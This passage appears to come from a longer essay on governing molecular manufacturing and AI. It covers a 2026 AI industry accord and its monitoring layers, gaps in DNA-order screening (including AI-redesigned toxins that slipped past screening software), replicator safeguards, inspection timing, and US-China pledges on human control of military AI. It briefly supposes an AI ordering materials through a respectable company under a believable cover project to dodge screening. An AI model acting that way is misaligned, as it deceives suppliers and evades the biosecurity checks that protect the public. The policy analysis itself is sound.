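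On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company could choose a fairly lenient auditor.

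The first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and bars models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. This clearly prohibits an AI from breaking into a factory's controls, but not from openly running a fully automated weapons plant for a paying customer. The accord limits what models do without permission, whereas Gubrud worried mostly about what governments would tell them to do. The companies did agree to meet regularly and update their standards, so they could add physical production later.

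The accord followed calls from technology leaders to slow down. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Slower AI progress would also slow automation, giving governments more time to adapt. But these steps apply to AI developers and would not restrict a robot manufacturer that already had a good enough model.

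### Screening biological orders

Yudkowsky's route to molecular manufacturing begins with an order to a commercial laboratory, and that order looks like an obvious place to stop it. Many companies that make DNA compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. In 2009, a group of large suppliers agreed to do this and to check their customers.

The checks have had serious gaps. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After the team and its partners improved the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Laboratories can also buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves.

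Even perfect screening of this kind would do little to stop molecular manufacturing. A protein that adds carbon to a crystal need not resemble any virus or poison, so the software would not flag it. CBN's tools aren't biological, and chemists make them by ordinary synthesis. Asking customers what they are doing would be more useful, but an AI could order through a respectable company with a believable research project. Screening is still worth improving because it makes a deliberate pandemic, like the one in the story of Sable, harder to cause.

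### Restrictions inside the machine

The best-known proposals for controlling assemblers themselves are the Foresight guidelines. They came out of a 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, and the Foresight Institute published them the following year and revised them later. Their main rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They recommend several ways of making sure of that:

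- A replicator could depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature.
- It could receive its instructions by broadcast, so that it would stop copying when the signal stopped.
- If it did carry its own blueprint, the blueprint could be encrypted so that any copying error would scramble the whole thing.
- It could have a fixed date on which it stops working, and keep records of what it has copied.

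Encrypting the blueprint is a clever way to keep replicators from evolving. A bacterium with one altered gene usually still works, and occasionally works better, so natural selection can act on the change. If one wrong digit made the entire blueprint unreadable, an altered replicator would have no offspring.

The vitamin would be something that the factory needs but cannot make, so its supplier could limit how much machinery a buyer made. This relies on incomplete closure, as with the parts sent from Earth in Ellery's lunar plans. But molecular manufacturing should be good at making chemicals, so there might be fewer suitable vitamins every year.

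These measures would work well against accidents, as would factories without free-living replicators. The measures are much weaker against an owner who wants to remove them. Similarly, many colour photocopiers detect banknotes and block copying, which stops casual forgers but not professionals with printing presses. Self-copying makes the problem worse for nanofactories, because someone who unlocks one could use it to make thousands without locks.

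The guidelines tried to deal with this by suggesting that developers share the technology only with people who agree to follow the rules, and that insurers offer discounts to those who comply. This was sensible advice for companies, but an insurance discount won't influence an army, and a government in an arms race would be the customer most likely to order a version without restrictions.

### Inspecting large facilities

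Gubrud had more confidence in inspection. He conceded that nobody could verify a ban on all military uses of assemblers. But he argued that the most threatening part of a build-up would be the quantity of weapons, and that a promise not to produce weapons in such quantities, or prepare factories to do so, "is not an unverifiable commitment". States could let their treaty partners keep monitoring equipment on their territory.

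How often inspectors must look depends on the doubling time T. Suppose that rivals start level and one begins copying in secret just after an inspection. If the others want to respond before it is k times as strong, then

time between inspections + time to respond ≤ T × log₂ k

For a threefold lead, the right-hand side is 1.58 times T. If robot factories doubled every year, inspections every six months would leave 13 months to respond. If machinery doubled every month, monthly inspections would leave two and a half weeks. If it doubled every 15 minutes, inspection and response together would have to take less than 24 minutes. Only automatic monitoring could work then, and the response would probably have to be automatic too.

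Very fast copying would be easy to spot. By Freitas's estimate, a tonne of machines that doubled every 15 minutes would give off about 110 megawatts of waste heat, enough for satellites to detect. A tonne that doubled once a day would give off only about 1.2 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial district. But thirty doublings, a billionfold increase, would still take only a month. Inspectors may therefore have the most trouble with machinery that copies itself in about a day, because it could become dangerous quickly but would be hard to find at first.

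Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as military. Umbrello and Baum expect molecular manufacturing to spread through many industries at once, as computers did, which would make it hard to confine to particular industries. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention face a milder version of this problem, because ordinary factories use many of the same chemicals as weapons makers. They inspect commercial plants too, and companies have come to accept the visits.

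No comparable system exists for robot factories, and weapons inspection has recently declined. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and inspectors had made no visits under it since 2020. If two countries with decades of practice can't keep inspections going, it is hard to be confident that inspectors could work in every large factory. But inspecting factories should be easier before anyone depends on them for weapons, as Gubrud argued. He noted that only people frightened of war naturally support arms control, and that there are fewest of them in peacetime, when arms control could achieve the most.

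### Space and Gubrud's security system

Apart from nuclear disarmament, Gubrud's most urgent proposal was a treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and against targeting objects in space from the ground. He was reacting partly to a 1997 American test of a laser against a satellite. Space is a good place to limit weapons because forces in orbit would at first depend on launches from Earth, which nobody can carry out secretly.

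The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional weapons. Since 2022 more than 30 countries have promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites. The United States has been planning orbital interceptors for its Golden Dome missile defence. Radar can show where a satellite is, but not always what it is for. A satellite that can grab a broken satellite to repair it could also seize someone else's working one.

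Gubrud thought separate treaties would not be enough in the end. He wanted states to accept intrusive inspection, cooperate militarily, and settle who owns resources in the sea and in space before the technology made those resources valuable. These arrangements would grow into an "integrated international security system", which he described as effectively a single global regime. Countries would keep their own laws and customs but give up the right to arm against each other.

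The difficulty is enforcement. If the system had no forces of its own, a state that cheated could get ahead before the others had rearmed. If it had strong automated forces, whoever commanded them could seize far more than one country. Gubrud knew that a world government might become a tyranny, and he relied on mutual agreement to prevent it. That was perhaps enough when soldiers could refuse orders. Automated forces would carry out any order, so the system would need several countries to approve any use of force, which would slow its response to the crises it was meant to handle. Abundance might give rivals a reason to agree, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

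### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, announced a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent later said the agenda included ways to test advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and alerts about serious incidents. He did not list factories or robots.

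Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. This would be an important promise if it held, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out at the end of the month in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi says AI should always remain under human control.

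The promise concerns crisis stability. It would help most against a war that machines start by mistake, and less against the coordinated ambush that Gubrud described. An attacker can have a person approve the strike hours in advance, while the defender has to respond within seconds, so it is under more pressure to leave people out. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions belong to people. The promise doesn't affect arms-race stability, because a country could keep a person in charge of every attack and still let its weapons factories double without limit.

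According to *APEC Summit* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia also declared at the Shenzhen meetings that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. This falls far short of the disarmament Gubrud wanted, though talks among all three would be a necessary start. His global regime looks further off, since Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

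The incident channel may be the easiest of these arrangements to extend. It is currently for AI incidents, but the two governments could agree to also use it for sudden, unexplained growth in automated production. A government that noticed such growth could then ask about it before deciding whether to start copying too.
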